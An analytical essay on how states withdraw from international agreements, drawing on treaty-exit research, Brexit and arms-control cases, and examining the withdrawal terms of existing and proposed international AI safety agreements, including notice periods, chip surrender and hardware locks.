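A small yearly risk adds up when an agreement has many members. If each of *n* members has the same chance *p* of leaving in any year, the chance that at least one leaves within *t* years is

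1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* × *t*).

Assume that *p* is 0.2%, which is within Helfer's range. Ten members over ten years make 100 chances to leave, so the probability of at least one exit is 1 − 0.998^100, or about 18%. With thirty members it is about 45%. The result depends heavily on the assumed rate:

| Yearly chance of exit per member | 2 members | 10 members | 30 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2% | 10% | 26% |
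| 0.2% | 4% | 18% | 45% |
| 0.5% | 10% | 39% | 78% |

This calculation unrealistically assumes that every member is equally likely to leave and that one state's departure does not change the chance of another's. Helfer examined 5,416 multilateral treaties concluded after 1945 and found that states had left only 191 of them, a few of which had lost many members.

For the same average number of exits, an agreement whose members leave in groups is less likely to lose any members but more likely to lose several at once. In the thirty-member agreement discussed earlier, the assumed rate implies an average of 0.6 exits in ten years. If exits are independent, the chance of losing at least one member is 45%, and the chance of losing three or more is about 2%. If states always leave in groups of three, both chances are about 18%.

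### Do exits spread?

*Contagion* means that one state's exit makes further exits more likely. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), von Borzyskowski and Vabulas name contagion among the main drivers of exits, citing their 2019 research. But they write in their 2026 brief that contagion is "not the norm".

These statements are compatible, because one exit can make another more likely even if most exits are not followed by more. Suppose a state leaves a thirty-member organisation, and this doubles each remaining member's yearly chance of leaving from 0.2% to 0.4%. The chance that at least one more leaves within a year rises from about 6% to 11%. This is a strong contagion effect, but about nine exits in ten would still not be followed by another within the year.

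According to the 2026 brief, economically or politically powerful states are an exception, and their exits do make others more likely. After Britain left the UN Industrial Development Organization in 2012, eight more states left by 2017, including France, Belgium and Denmark. But Britain's exit may not have caused the others, since several of these governments were cutting their budgets in those years and could have reached the same decision separately. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas find that members of the International Whaling Commission left around the same time because they all objected to the same whaling limits. The largest clusters of exits came with political upheaval, when the Axis powers and others left the League of Nations in the 1930s and the Soviet bloc left several UN bodies around 1950.

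Brexit led many observers to expect further departures from the EU. Walter (2021), in *Brexit Domino?*, argues that voters learn from another country's exit whether leaving is feasible and desirable, so a smoother exit should make them more willing to leave. The EU's remaining members negotiated as a bloc and refused to let Britain keep the benefits of the single market without its obligations. Public support for integration rose in other member states after the referendum, and no other government has started the Article 50 procedure.

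Support may have risen partly because Europe's economy recovered in the same years. The refusal to accommodate Britain is still a good explanation for why no other member followed it out, because other governments could see what Britain was losing. The threat of the same loss worked because full access to the single market is an *excludable benefit*, a gain from an agreement that members can deny to a state that leaves.

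The remaining members stayed united after Brexit. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas summarise research which found that the EU defended itself but did not reform or integrate further in response. In 2020 it did agree to borrow jointly on a large scale, which Britain might have resisted, but the pandemic explains that decision better than Brexit does.

### What happens to the agreement

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014. They counted an organisation as dead once it had fewer than three members, had gone ten years without a full meeting or had closed its secretariat, and 136 met that test. They used a survival model, a statistical method that estimates how an event changes the risk of death afterwards.

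An ordinary member's exit had no detectable effect on an organisation's survival. Neither did several exits at once, although an earlier draft, *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?*, had suggested that they could speed up an organisation's end. A founding member's exit did raise the risk. The estimated chance that the organisation would end in the following year was about five times the usual 0.7%, so more than 95% of organisations would still survive the year. This estimate is very imprecise because the data include only 74 exits by founders, and the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20. Britain was not a founding member of the EU, so the EU's survival fits the pattern.

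The study also found that organisations were more likely to survive after an economically powerful member left, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. The estimated effect is so extreme that probably no organisation died in the year after such an exit. With 100 such exits and a 0.7% risk of death after each, there would be about an even chance of seeing no deaths even if the exits had no effect. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report mostly similar results over longer periods, and suggest that remaining members may find it easier to agree once a powerful dissenter has gone.

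An organisation can survive and still achieve less than before. *After Exit* (Heinkelmann-Wild, 2021) examines 115 cases from 1945 to 2020 in which the United States withdrew from an international institution, failed to ratify an agreement it had signed, or cut off all its funding. It compares membership, commitment to the rules and regular meetings in the ten years before and after. About 65% of the institutions held steady or improved on all three measures, including 80% of organisations but only 55% of agreements.

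Institutions were about 29 percentage points less likely to hold up where the United States was essential to solving the problem. Heinkelmann-Wild judged how essential it was from press reports and academic studies, so knowing the outcome may have influenced the judgement. The clearest failure is the Iran nuclear deal, which limited Iran's nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left it in 2018 and pressured the other parties, and Iran stopped complying. In contrast, the remaining members of the Paris Agreement strengthened its rules after the first American exit.

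### What happens to the leaver

Schmidt tested whether leaving a treaty makes other states less willing to cooperate with the leaver. The test compared members of the abandoned treaty with similar non-members, before and after the exit, by counting how many treaties each group joined that already included the leaver. Only fellow members became less cooperative, whereas damage to the leaver's general reputation should have affected both groups. Over seven years, fellow members ratified 7.9% fewer such treaties than expected, relative to non-members. For an average treaty with about 25 members, that means 29 fewer ratifications out of an expected 368.

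The effect is therefore real but modest. Schmidt found no decline before the exits, which suggests relations were not already deteriorating. But a government that leaves a treaty may offend the same partners in other ways at the same time, and the comparison cannot separate the two causes. Schmidt also found that exits from economic and security treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects. This result is little evidence about security treaties in particular, because 121 of the 222 first exits in the data were from economic treaties and only nine from security treaties.

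Other harms are less direct. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2025) report in a summary of their book, *Exit from International Organizations*, that firms that rate political risk are more likely to downgrade a country after it leaves an organisation, and that countries that leave are less likely to win a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

About half of the states that leave later return, according to the 2026 brief, while the 2024 study put the share at 40%. States that left recently have had less time to return, so the eventual share may be higher than either figure. The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, in the 1980s, returned in 2003, left again in 2018 and returned in 2023. It is due to leave for a third time on 31 December 2026.

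### The American list of 66

In January 2026 the United States announced plans to leave 66 international bodies, about half of them part of the UN. Most of these departures would not count as withdrawals under the definition used by von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, who found 387 withdrawals by all states in more than a century. Only a handful of the 66 bodies, such as the International Tropical Timber Organization, are formal organisations by that definition, and the United States belongs to about 90 such organisations. Some of the other bodies, including the United Nations University, have no member states, so there is no membership to give up.

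The list does not include the UN itself or the World Bank, where the United States has a great deal of power. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that the United States is leaving bodies where it has less influence and whose aims the Trump administration does not share. They think a later president may rejoin some of them.

The United States also left the WHO. The remaining members agreed a pandemic treaty without it, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that those members might not have reached agreement if the United States had taken part. However, the treaty does not bind the world's largest economy.

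### Exits where security was at stake

Security treaties make up about 9% of the treaties in Schmidt's data but only 4% of the first exits, so states seem to leave them less readily than other treaties. There are too few cases to learn much about the consequences from statistics. The three most instructive cases are below, with notice periods taken from the treaty texts.

| Treaty | Notice required | Notice given |
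|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | six months | United States: 13 December 2001, effective 13 June 2002 |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | three months | North Korea: 12 March 1993, suspended a day before taking effect; declared effective at once on 10 January 2003 |
| Landmine ban (1997) | six months, or until the end of any war the leaver is fighting | Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania: 27 June 2025; Finland: 10 July 2025; Poland: 20 August 2025 |

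The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against nuclear missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if it could not stop the other from striking back. A party could leave if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. Helfer notes that arms control treaties often require such reasons but let the departing state judge whether they exist. President George W. Bush cited the danger of missile attacks by terrorists or hostile states and gave the required six months' notice. The treaty had only two sides, so the American exit ended it, and the United States then built defences that the treaty had prohibited. The day after the exit took effect, Russia declared that it was no longer bound by START II, a nuclear missile treaty that had never come into force. But the two governments had already signed a new agreement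 to cut their deployed warheads, so cooperation on arms control did not collapse.

Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty that do not have nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. When North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, it argued that it had served all but one day of its notice ten years earlier. The argument is weak, because the Vienna Convention lets a state cancel its notice but has no rule that lets it pause the notice period and resume it a decade later. The treaty's members have never formally settled whether North Korea has left. It tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. The withdrawal probably did not cause its weapons programme, since inspectors had already found it in breach in 1993. The treaty survived, and no other state withdrew in the next twenty years.

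The landmine ban prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring mines designed to injure people. The five states that gave notice in 2025 all border Russia, which never joined, and they said that its invasion of Ukraine had changed the threat they faced. The three Baltic states' exits took effect that December, and those of Finland and Poland early in 2026. The convention had about 165 members, so if each had independently had a 0.2% chance of giving notice in a given year, the chance of five or more doing so in a single year would have been about one in 40,000. The exits were clearly not independent, but they look more like the result of a shared cause than of contagion, because the five governments were reacting to the same threat and several of them coordinated their announcements. The convention still has more than 150 members. Finland and Lithuania planned to start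 producing mines.

Ukraine could not leave in the same way because its exit would not have taken effect until the war ended. In July 2025 it instead announced that it was suspending the convention, which the text does not provide for. The wartime rule is meant to keep states bound when they are most tempted to use mines, but it also gives a state that fears an invasion a reason to leave while it is still at peace, as these five did.

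## Exit terms in international AI agreements

Outside the EU, no AI agreement in force in December 2026 requires a state to wait before leaving. One AI treaty has a withdrawal clause, but the treaty has not taken effect. The landmine ban, by contrast, required the five states that left it to wait six months.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which the Council of Europe (2024) opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024, commits each party to "adopt or maintain" measures that keep AI consistent with human rights and democratic government. Its principles include transparency, accountability, equality, privacy and reliability. When an AI system significantly affects people's human rights, they must be able to complain to an authority and to learn enough about the system to contest its decisions. Governments must also assess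 the risks, require testing before first use "where appropriate", and consider whether to ban some uses.

These duties are general, and a state can meet many of them with its existing laws. The convention also omits most of what an AI safety agreement would cover. It does not apply to national defence, it lets parties exempt work that protects their national security, and it largely excludes research on systems not yet available for use. A company training a dangerous model in its own data centre would mostly fall outside the convention until it released the model.

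Governments must apply the convention to their own authorities but can choose how to deal with private companies. Norway declared that it would apply the principles to companies directly, while Ukraine chose to take "other appropriate measures". No court enforces these commitments, but the parties report to a conference of all members within two years of joining and settle disputes by negotiation.

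A party can leave the convention at any time by giving notice, without stating a reason. The exit takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period, so notice received on 10 January ends membership on 1 May. A party can also loosen its commitments without leaving by amending its declaration about private companies, which it may do at any time if it still respects the convention's purpose. The EU's declaration relies on its AI Act. Ten weeks after ratifying the convention, the EU postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems, so its commitment on companies will be weaker until those duties apply.

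The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, an official register, listed 21 signatories on 23 October 2026, including Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan. Only the EU, which is not a Council of Europe member, had ratified, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). Three Council of Europe members and one other signatory therefore still have to ratify. Even if all four had done so the day after the register's count, the three-month wait would have delayed entry into force until 1 February 2027.

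Several web pages misstate which countries have joined the Council of Europe's AI convention. In August 2025, Werner updated *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (2024) to say that the convention would take effect that November, after Britain, France and Norway had ratified it. Britain and Norway have only signed, and France does not appear in the register. CADE's *European Union ratifies Council of Europe AI convention* describes individual EU countries as parties alongside the EU. None of them has signed separately, although EU law binds them to agreements that the EU concludes.

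A country that has signed a treaty but not ratified it has almost no obligations to withdraw from. Under the Vienna Convention it has a duty not to defeat the treaty's purpose, but it can end that duty by announcing that it will not ratify.

### Promises that anyone can drop

The best-known international commitments on AI safety are political statements. At the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed a declaration on the risks of the most capable models. In February 2025 the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration of the Paris summit, which about 60 other countries supported. Neither country had to withdraw from anything, because the earlier declarations did not oblige them to sign later ones.

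Company commitments work in much the same way. In Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks, to define the risks they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below those limits. Each company sets its own limits and can easily rewrite them. In February 2025, Google removed from its website a separate 2018 pledge not to design AI for weapons. A promise is harder to drop when a law backs it. A developer that abandons the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must still obey the AI Act and show its compliance some other way.

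The network of national AI safety institutes began work in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the EU. Its members compare methods of testing models and have run joint tests. No treaty created the network, so a government can leave by no longer taking part. It can also remain a member and change what its institute does. In 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the United States turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

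One drawback of easy exit is that nobody can tell when it has happened. Formal notice gives the other members a date and some time to react. When a government loses interest in a declaration, the other members get neither, and counts of treaty exits do not include its departure.

### The US-China talks and the Manchester Compact

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue in September 2026, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). Days later, during Xi Jinping's state visit, they agreed to hold another by November and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the two governments. Both give the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits", and neither limits what either country may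 build.

Trump and Xi agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI at their third summit of the year, in Shenzhen on 19 November (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). They discussed superintelligence but did not settle on a definition. The United States had tightened its limits on selling advanced AI chips to China shortly before the meeting. The US government also reported an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, but Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that neither side has explained how this would work. When an understanding is this vague, it is hard to tell what would count as breaking it or leaving it.

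Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an even earlier stage. The Prime Minister's Office set out four guardrails on 30 November:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

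The announcement of the Compact specifies no legal form, notice period or penalty. G20 declarations are not legally binding, so the Compact would probably be another political promise unless governments turned it into a treaty or national laws. Krasodomski (2026) argues in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs the support of the United States and China. Both belong to the G20, which gives Britain a way to reach them, but a text that both would accept may be weak.

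### A treaty that takes away the leaver's chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes much stricter terms. It contains a full draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects AI far more capable than people to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. The treaty would stop the development of such AI worldwide until researchers could show that it was safe, which might take decades.

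The draft bans training any model with more than 10^24 computing operations and requires approval and monitoring for training above 10^22. It also requires owners to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a monitored facility. An Executive Council, at first made up of only the United States and China, governs the agreement, and a Coalition Technical Body conducts inspections.

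The agreement has no end date. A state may leave if it decides that "extraordinary events" have jeopardised its supreme interests, wording familiar from arms control. It must give twelve months' notice, the same as in the Outer Space Treaty and longer than the 90 days in the Chemical Weapons Convention.

During those twelve months, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build or run dangerous AI after it leaves. It must transfer its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a place the Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they found little precedent for these requirements in older withdrawal clauses. They justify them by the danger that one state would leave to race to superintelligence and others would follow.

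A state that leaves the agreement can still be the target of what the draft calls protective actions. If there is credible evidence that any state is working towards superintelligence, a member may sabotage the work by cyberattack, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb the facilities. Except in emergencies, the member must first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must also publish its reasons and the conditions under which it would stop. The other members promise not to retaliate, and the Council reviews each action afterwards.

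The duty to give up chips has a fairly firm legal basis because it applies while the state is still a member. The threat of force afterwards has a much weaker one. A treaty cannot bind a state that has left it, so an attack would have to count as self-defence under the UN Charter, and many international lawyers would not accept a data centre under construction as an imminent armed attack. The draft's precedent is the sanctions that the Security Council imposed on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test. Their authority came from the Charter, not the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the United States and China can each veto any similar resolution.

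The draft would also be hardest to enforce against the two countries that matter most, the Council's first two members. Inspecting a suspicious site requires the Council's consensus, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each could still rely on its own intelligence services, but if one refused to surrender its chips, the other could respond only with economic pressure or by attacking a nuclear power.

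### A five-year limit with a short way out

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) starts from the neglected question of when such limits should end. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed a cap on training computation, while some states remain outside it. Members cannot shut down one another's chips, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

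Finke judges each possible rule for loosening the cap by four criteria, in this order of importance:

1. **Accuracy.** The rule should loosen the cap only when the danger has really fallen, even if companies try to game it.
2. **Sovereignty.** A government whose view of AI changes should have a lawful way out, or it may simply break the agreement.
3. **Verifiability.** Everyone should be able to tell whether the condition has been met.
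4. **Precedent.** States trust arrangements that have worked before.

No rule does well on all four. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but the date may arrive while AI is still dangerous. Waiting for real progress in safety research would be the most accurate rule, but there is no agreed way to measure that progress. Finke also considers waiting for a period without serious AI incidents, but someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause an incident on purpose, and a quiet period under the cap would be weak evidence of what would happen without it.

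Finke therefore recommends a five-year cap. During that time, a new organisation would work out the conditions for loosening it, which would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. If the members could not agree on the conditions by the end of the five years, they could extend the cap by two years or let it end. The model is the 1985 Vienna Convention on the ozone layer, which committed states to research and led to binding limits two years later, but Finke puts the limits first.

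The deadline is the weakness, because if an extension needs every member's agreement, a state that wants the cap gone only has to refuse for five years. Finke suggests letting a smaller group of members decide, which would remove that veto but give the outvoted states more reason to withdraw.

### Where the four months come from

A member could also leave early, after "extraordinary events", with four months' notice. Finke derives that figure from a scenario in which a lagging state outside the agreement obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building a data centre for them. The members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead.

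Let B be the time the outside state needs to build, D the delay before a member notices and gives notice, and N the notice period. If the member already has suitable data centres and both countries need equally long to train a model, the member can start no later than its rival only if

N ≤ B − D.

Finke cites two building times from the research group Epoch AI. The fastest planned gigawatt-scale data centre would take 12 months, and the fastest frontier data centre so far took about 4 months. Finke uses the shorter time, which gives N = 4 if D is zero.

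| Building time | Delay before giving notice | Longest notice that keeps the member level |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | none | 4 months |
| 4 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 11 months |
| 12 months | none | 12 months |

Four months is therefore the longest notice period that works against the fastest known builder, and only if the member reacts on the first day, which governments rarely do. But Finke expects the members' models to keep improving under the cap through better data and algorithms, so a member would probably start with a lead and could lose a month or two without falling behind.

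The result depends heavily on the size of the cap. Finke assumes a cap at roughly the scale of one American data centre's share of a current frontier training run. Under the much lower cap that Scher and colleagues propose, an outside state would hardly need to build anything. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed performs about 10^15 operations a second, so 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in

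10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 10^15) = 1,000,000 seconds,

or about 12 days. Those chips draw around 0.7 megawatts, which many existing buildings could supply. The same cluster could exceed the cap tenfold in under four months. With B close to zero, no notice period would be short enough, and the members would have to stop the outside state from getting the chips.

### Checking the treaties

Finke also reviews the exit terms of earlier treaties in an appendix, and some of its details are wrong.

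| Treaty | Finke's appendix | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | six months' notice | three months |
| Washington Naval Treaty (1922) | Japan gave notice after a "24-year period" | Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, nearly 13 years after signing |
| New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty | extended one month before it expired | the extension took effect on 3 February 2021, two days before expiry |
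| Paris Agreement | United States used the exit clause shortly after the agreement took effect | it announced its exit in 2017 but could not give formal notice until November 2019 |

The four-month recommendation still holds, since it is based on building times. The correct notice period for leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the main nuclear treaty, makes the recommendation look less lax, because it is shorter than four months. Four months is still short by general standards, at the 28th percentile of the 86 agreements Finke cites, so most require more notice.

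Finke would drop the withdrawal clause if no outside state could build frontier AI, partly because of the "relative success" of the Washington Naval Treaty, which limited the size of the great powers' battleships. But that treaty is poor evidence that states can do without a withdrawal clause, because any member could end it with two years' notice. Japan gave notice, and the treaty ended for all five members on 31 December 1936.

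### One departure under both drafts

| | Scher and colleagues | Finke |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | unlimited | five years, with a possible two more |
| Grounds for leaving | extraordinary events | extraordinary events |
| Notice | 12 months | 4 months |
| Duties during notice | keep to the limits and give up large chip clusters | keep to the limits |
| After exit | sanctions or force if it pursues superintelligence | free to train |

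Suppose an outside state starts building a large data centre on 1 January, and a member with its own AI industry gives notice on 1 February.

Under Finke's terms, the member is free on 1 June. If the outside state matches the four-month record, its data centre opens on 1 May, a month earlier. If the outside state needs a year, the member has a seven-month head start. Nothing in Finke's proposal forbids the member from buying chips and designing its training run during the notice period.

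Under the other draft, the member must obey the limits until the following 1 February. By then the outside state will have finished its data centre, at whichever speed it builds, and the member will have given up its own. Leaving would put the member further behind than staying. A worried government would do better to remain a member and press the coalition to cut off the outside state's supply of chips or, if that failed, to destroy the chips it already has.

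The two proposals differ less in principle than their notice periods suggest. Finke wants an exit because some state outside the agreement might be able to build frontier AI. Scher and colleagues expect the coalition to prevent that, and they estimated in 2025 that if only the United States and China stopped, the next country would need a couple of years to catch up. Members would rarely need to leave if they are right. But if the coalition fails to stop an outside state, perhaps because that state has nuclear weapons or a protector on the Council, their draft gives members no lawful way to respond in time, and some would probably break it. Helfer's warning about exit terms that are too strict applies here.

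### Terms that deter and terms that tempt

The strict draft could deter states from joining. Its twelve-month notice period is common enough, but its requirement that a departing state ship its chip-making machines abroad or destroy them is not. Taiwan's economy depends on making advanced chips, so this clause would make withdrawal practically impossible for it. The Council can also amend the text by its own consensus, while members outside the Council can only make recommendations. A government that dislikes an amendment would have to accept it or withdraw and lose its chip-making machines.

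Scher and colleagues expect most countries to join because of US and Chinese influence, security benefits, access to AI infrastructure and, where necessary, sanctions. These might work on small states, but they do not explain why the United States and China would accept such terms themselves. Scher and colleagues answer that the leaders of both countries would first have to become convinced of the danger, and admit that the political will does not yet exist.

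Under loose exit terms, one member's notice to leave could start a race. Suppose two rivals are both members and one gives notice on 1 March. If the other follows on 8 March, it will be free to train one week after the first, whether the notice period is four months or twelve. Because the first to leave gains only as much time as its rival takes to respond, every government would want to respond at once, and a single notice could end the agreement within days.

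A longer notice period does not remove that incentive, but it gives diplomats more time to persuade both sides to stay, as they did when the United States cancelled its exit from the Universal Postal Union. It also gives both sides more time to prepare. A clause that froze chip purchases and data centre construction during the notice period would help prevent this. It would be much milder than surrendering everything, though inspectors would have to be able to check compliance.

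### Locks on the chips

Hardware might make exit less dangerous without making it illegal. Scher and colleagues describe three ways to do this but leave them out of their draft. The United States and China could install kill switches in each other's large clusters, so that either could permanently shut down the other's. Manufacturers could build new chips with locks that need regular approval from several countries, and members would stop approving the chips of a state that left. Or countries could place their most important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them.

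All three would make computing power a benefit that can be withheld. The licensing scheme is the most practical, because the chips stop working unless the other members act to keep them running, much as Britain's access to EU data lapses unless the Commission renews it. A kill switch requires someone to decide to shut the chips down, possibly in a crisis, and the other side might treat that as an attack.

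The locks on the chips would have to withstand tampering by a state that planned to leave the agreement. That state would have the chips in its own buildings and months to work on them. Scher and colleagues concede that tracking chips through their firmware, the built-in software that controls them, would not stop a determined government. Locks built into the chip might be harder to defeat, but chips sold before the scheme began would not have them, and a country with its own chip factories could make new chips without them.

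A chip lock that restrains a state after it leaves an agreement also makes it vulnerable while it is a member. Its hospitals and banks may run on chips that foreign governments can switch off, and those governments might threaten to do so in a dispute unrelated to AI. Countries that could not make their own chips would have the least choice about accepting this risk, and the most reason to want a say in when other members could withhold approval for the chips to run.

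## Does Brexit predict what happens when a state leaves an AI safety agreement?

Britain's record could support a reassuring argument about AI:

1. Britain stayed close to the rules it left.
2. It did so because Parliament had copied those rules into British law, because companies disliked complying with two sets of rules, and because the EU could withdraw valuable access.
3. An AI safety agreement would put similar pressures on a state that left it.
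4. So that state would also stay close to the old limits.

The argument is only about the leaver's conduct. An agreement could survive an exit, with its remaining members still complying, while the leaver went back to building what it had banned. The answer also depends on which agreement the state leaves. The Council of Europe's convention requires so little that a state could leave it and change almost nothing. The hard case is an agreement that limits how powerful AI may become, like those that Finke and Scher and colleagues propose.

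### How close Britain stayed, and why

Britain kept most of the EU rules it had on the day it left, but it has not followed most of the rules the EU made after 2020. Data protection is the best evidence that Britain stayed close, since British and EU law in that area still differ little.

A bigger weakness of the comparison is that the reasons for leaving would probably differ. The referendum campaign included almost no discussion of which EU laws Britain should drop, and the GDPR was just one of thousands of rules that Britain left at the same time. An AI agreement would cover one subject, and a state would most likely leave because it wanted to do what the agreement forbade. Japan resumed commercial whaling the day after it left the whaling commission, and Finland and Lithuania planned to make landmines after leaving the treaty that bans them. Those exits resemble an AI exit more than Brexit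 does, and they suggest that a state leaving an AI agreement would abandon its rules.

Brexit would be the better guide if a state left for a reason unrelated to AI, for example as part of a general retreat from international bodies like the American decision to leave 66 of them. Its government might then have no particular wish to change its AI law.

There is some evidence for all three causes in the argument. Ministers accepted the CE mark because two approval systems cost too much, and Labour dropped the data reforms that most endangered adequacy. But Britain also kept some EU rules because it had too few officials to review almost 7,000 instruments. That shortage would not restrain a government that had left an agreement over AI, because it would have one law to change and a strong wish to change it. Finance may be the more useful British example, because ministers cared about the subject,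 had little EU access to lose, and changed the rules.

### Would the same pressures apply?

A state that left an AI safety agreement would probably inherit law from it. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues requires every member to have an agency that penalises banned research, and to pass laws where necessary. Those laws would remain after the state left.

Duplicate compliance costs gave British exporters a reason to want rules close to the EU's, but they would do much less to keep a state that left an AI safety agreement close to its limits. A cap on AI training limits what a company may build, so a developer free of the cap could sell a better product than its competitors. Its country's AI industry would probably lobby to abandon the old limits. The remaining members could refuse to buy AI trained above the cap, but they would have to know how the developer trained it and be willing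 to do without it.

Members could withhold chips from a state that leaves, which looks most like the EU's control over data. Chips become outdated within a few years, so a leaver without a chip industry would soon feel the loss. But a state could join, build its own chip factories with imported equipment, and then leave. If Anyone Builds It's *Article VI AI chip production monitoring*, a commentary on a draft treaty, raises this worry and suggests stricter limits on selling the equipment than on selling chips. Data adequacy has no such loophole, because a British company cannot stockpile next year's data from its EU customers.

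Members could also share AI technology with states that accept limits. *IAEA Solution* (2022), a draft paper that models such a bargain, finds that it works only if the technology gap between the states is neither too small nor too large. That is a problem for a US-China agreement, because a state close to the frontier gains little from what others share.

Concern for its reputation might also restrain a state that leaves, but Finke points out that reputation is most valuable if states with and without advanced AI still gain from trading with each other, which is uncertain. A government that expected AI to make it self-sufficient would care less about its reputation.

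### The two settings compared

| Feature | Britain and the EU | An agreement to limit powerful AI |
|---|---|---|
| Can members withhold the benefits? | Mostly: market access and data | Partly: chips and models, but not the lower risk of catastrophe |
| Does the leaver gain by moving first? | Very little | Possibly a great deal, if it is near the frontier |
| Can others see a breach? | Usually, since laws are public | Large data centres yes, research and small projects much less |
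| Does domestic law carry the rules after exit? | Yes, Parliament copied them | Only if members passed laws, and only at the old limits |
| How many members matter? | No single member proved essential | Perhaps two |
| How fast does the technology change? | Slowly enough for a review every four years | Fast enough to weaken a limit within that time |

Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans explain in *Insuring the weak* that an exit clause undermines an organisation that provides public goods, which everyone enjoys, but not one that provides club goods, which members can withhold from outsiders. The single market is mostly a club good. Protection from an AI catastrophe is a public good, so a state that left an AI safety agreement would still be safer because of the others' restraint, while no longer having to restrain itself.

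The evidence on detecting breaches is mixed. Plan A is a 2026 proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to control AI development together. *Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by a contributor to the plan, reports the planners' estimate that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. The planners also estimate that a state hiding the other 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them.

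Research is harder to monitor than chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 possible ways to monitor it, but Scher and colleagues concede that a few researchers with ordinary hardware could pursue a new approach to AI unnoticed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that a careful cheat looks for the weakest check. If inspectors would find a hidden data centre nine times in ten but notice the misuse of a declared one only three times in ten, a careful cheat would misuse a declared one, and the inspectors' chance of catching the cheat would be about three in ten.

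An AI safety agreement would have few important members, which makes it easier for rivals to cooperate but means each exit does more damage. The EU continued with 27 members after Britain left, whereas the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended when one of its two sides left.

### Trade regulation or arms control?

Many writers on AI agreements compare them with arms control. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) calls the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties the strongest precedents for binding AI rules because they combine legal duties with technical inspections. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) also uses the nuclear comparison, partly because AI researchers already understand deterrence. It grants that telecommunications standards and chemical weapons treaties also offer lessons, but omits them for clarity. That is reasonable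 in a short paper, but it does not show that the nuclear comparison fits best.

Arms control successes such as the ban on chemical weapons may even make restraint on AI look easier than it would be. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) makes a strong case for this. It compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons on eight dimensions, using the author's own ratings. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and hard to control, so armies lost little by giving them up. AI's civilian and military uses depend on the same models and hardware, and companies would keep developing it even if armies agreed to stop.

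The best argument for the trade comparison is that successful treaties have often used trade. The Non-Proliferation Treaty offers members access to civilian nuclear technology in return for restraint. The Montreal Protocol, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, restricted trade in those chemicals with non-members, and nearly every country joined. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) notes that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so AI agreements could use trade in the same way.

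Researchers have also proposed models other than these two. The review *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds proposals based on the UN's civil aviation agency, the climate science panel, the physics laboratory CERN and financial standard-setters. It also reports the view that several overlapping institutions may end up governing AI. In that case, a state that left one might remain bound by others, as Britain remained bound by the European Convention on Human Rights after leaving the EU.

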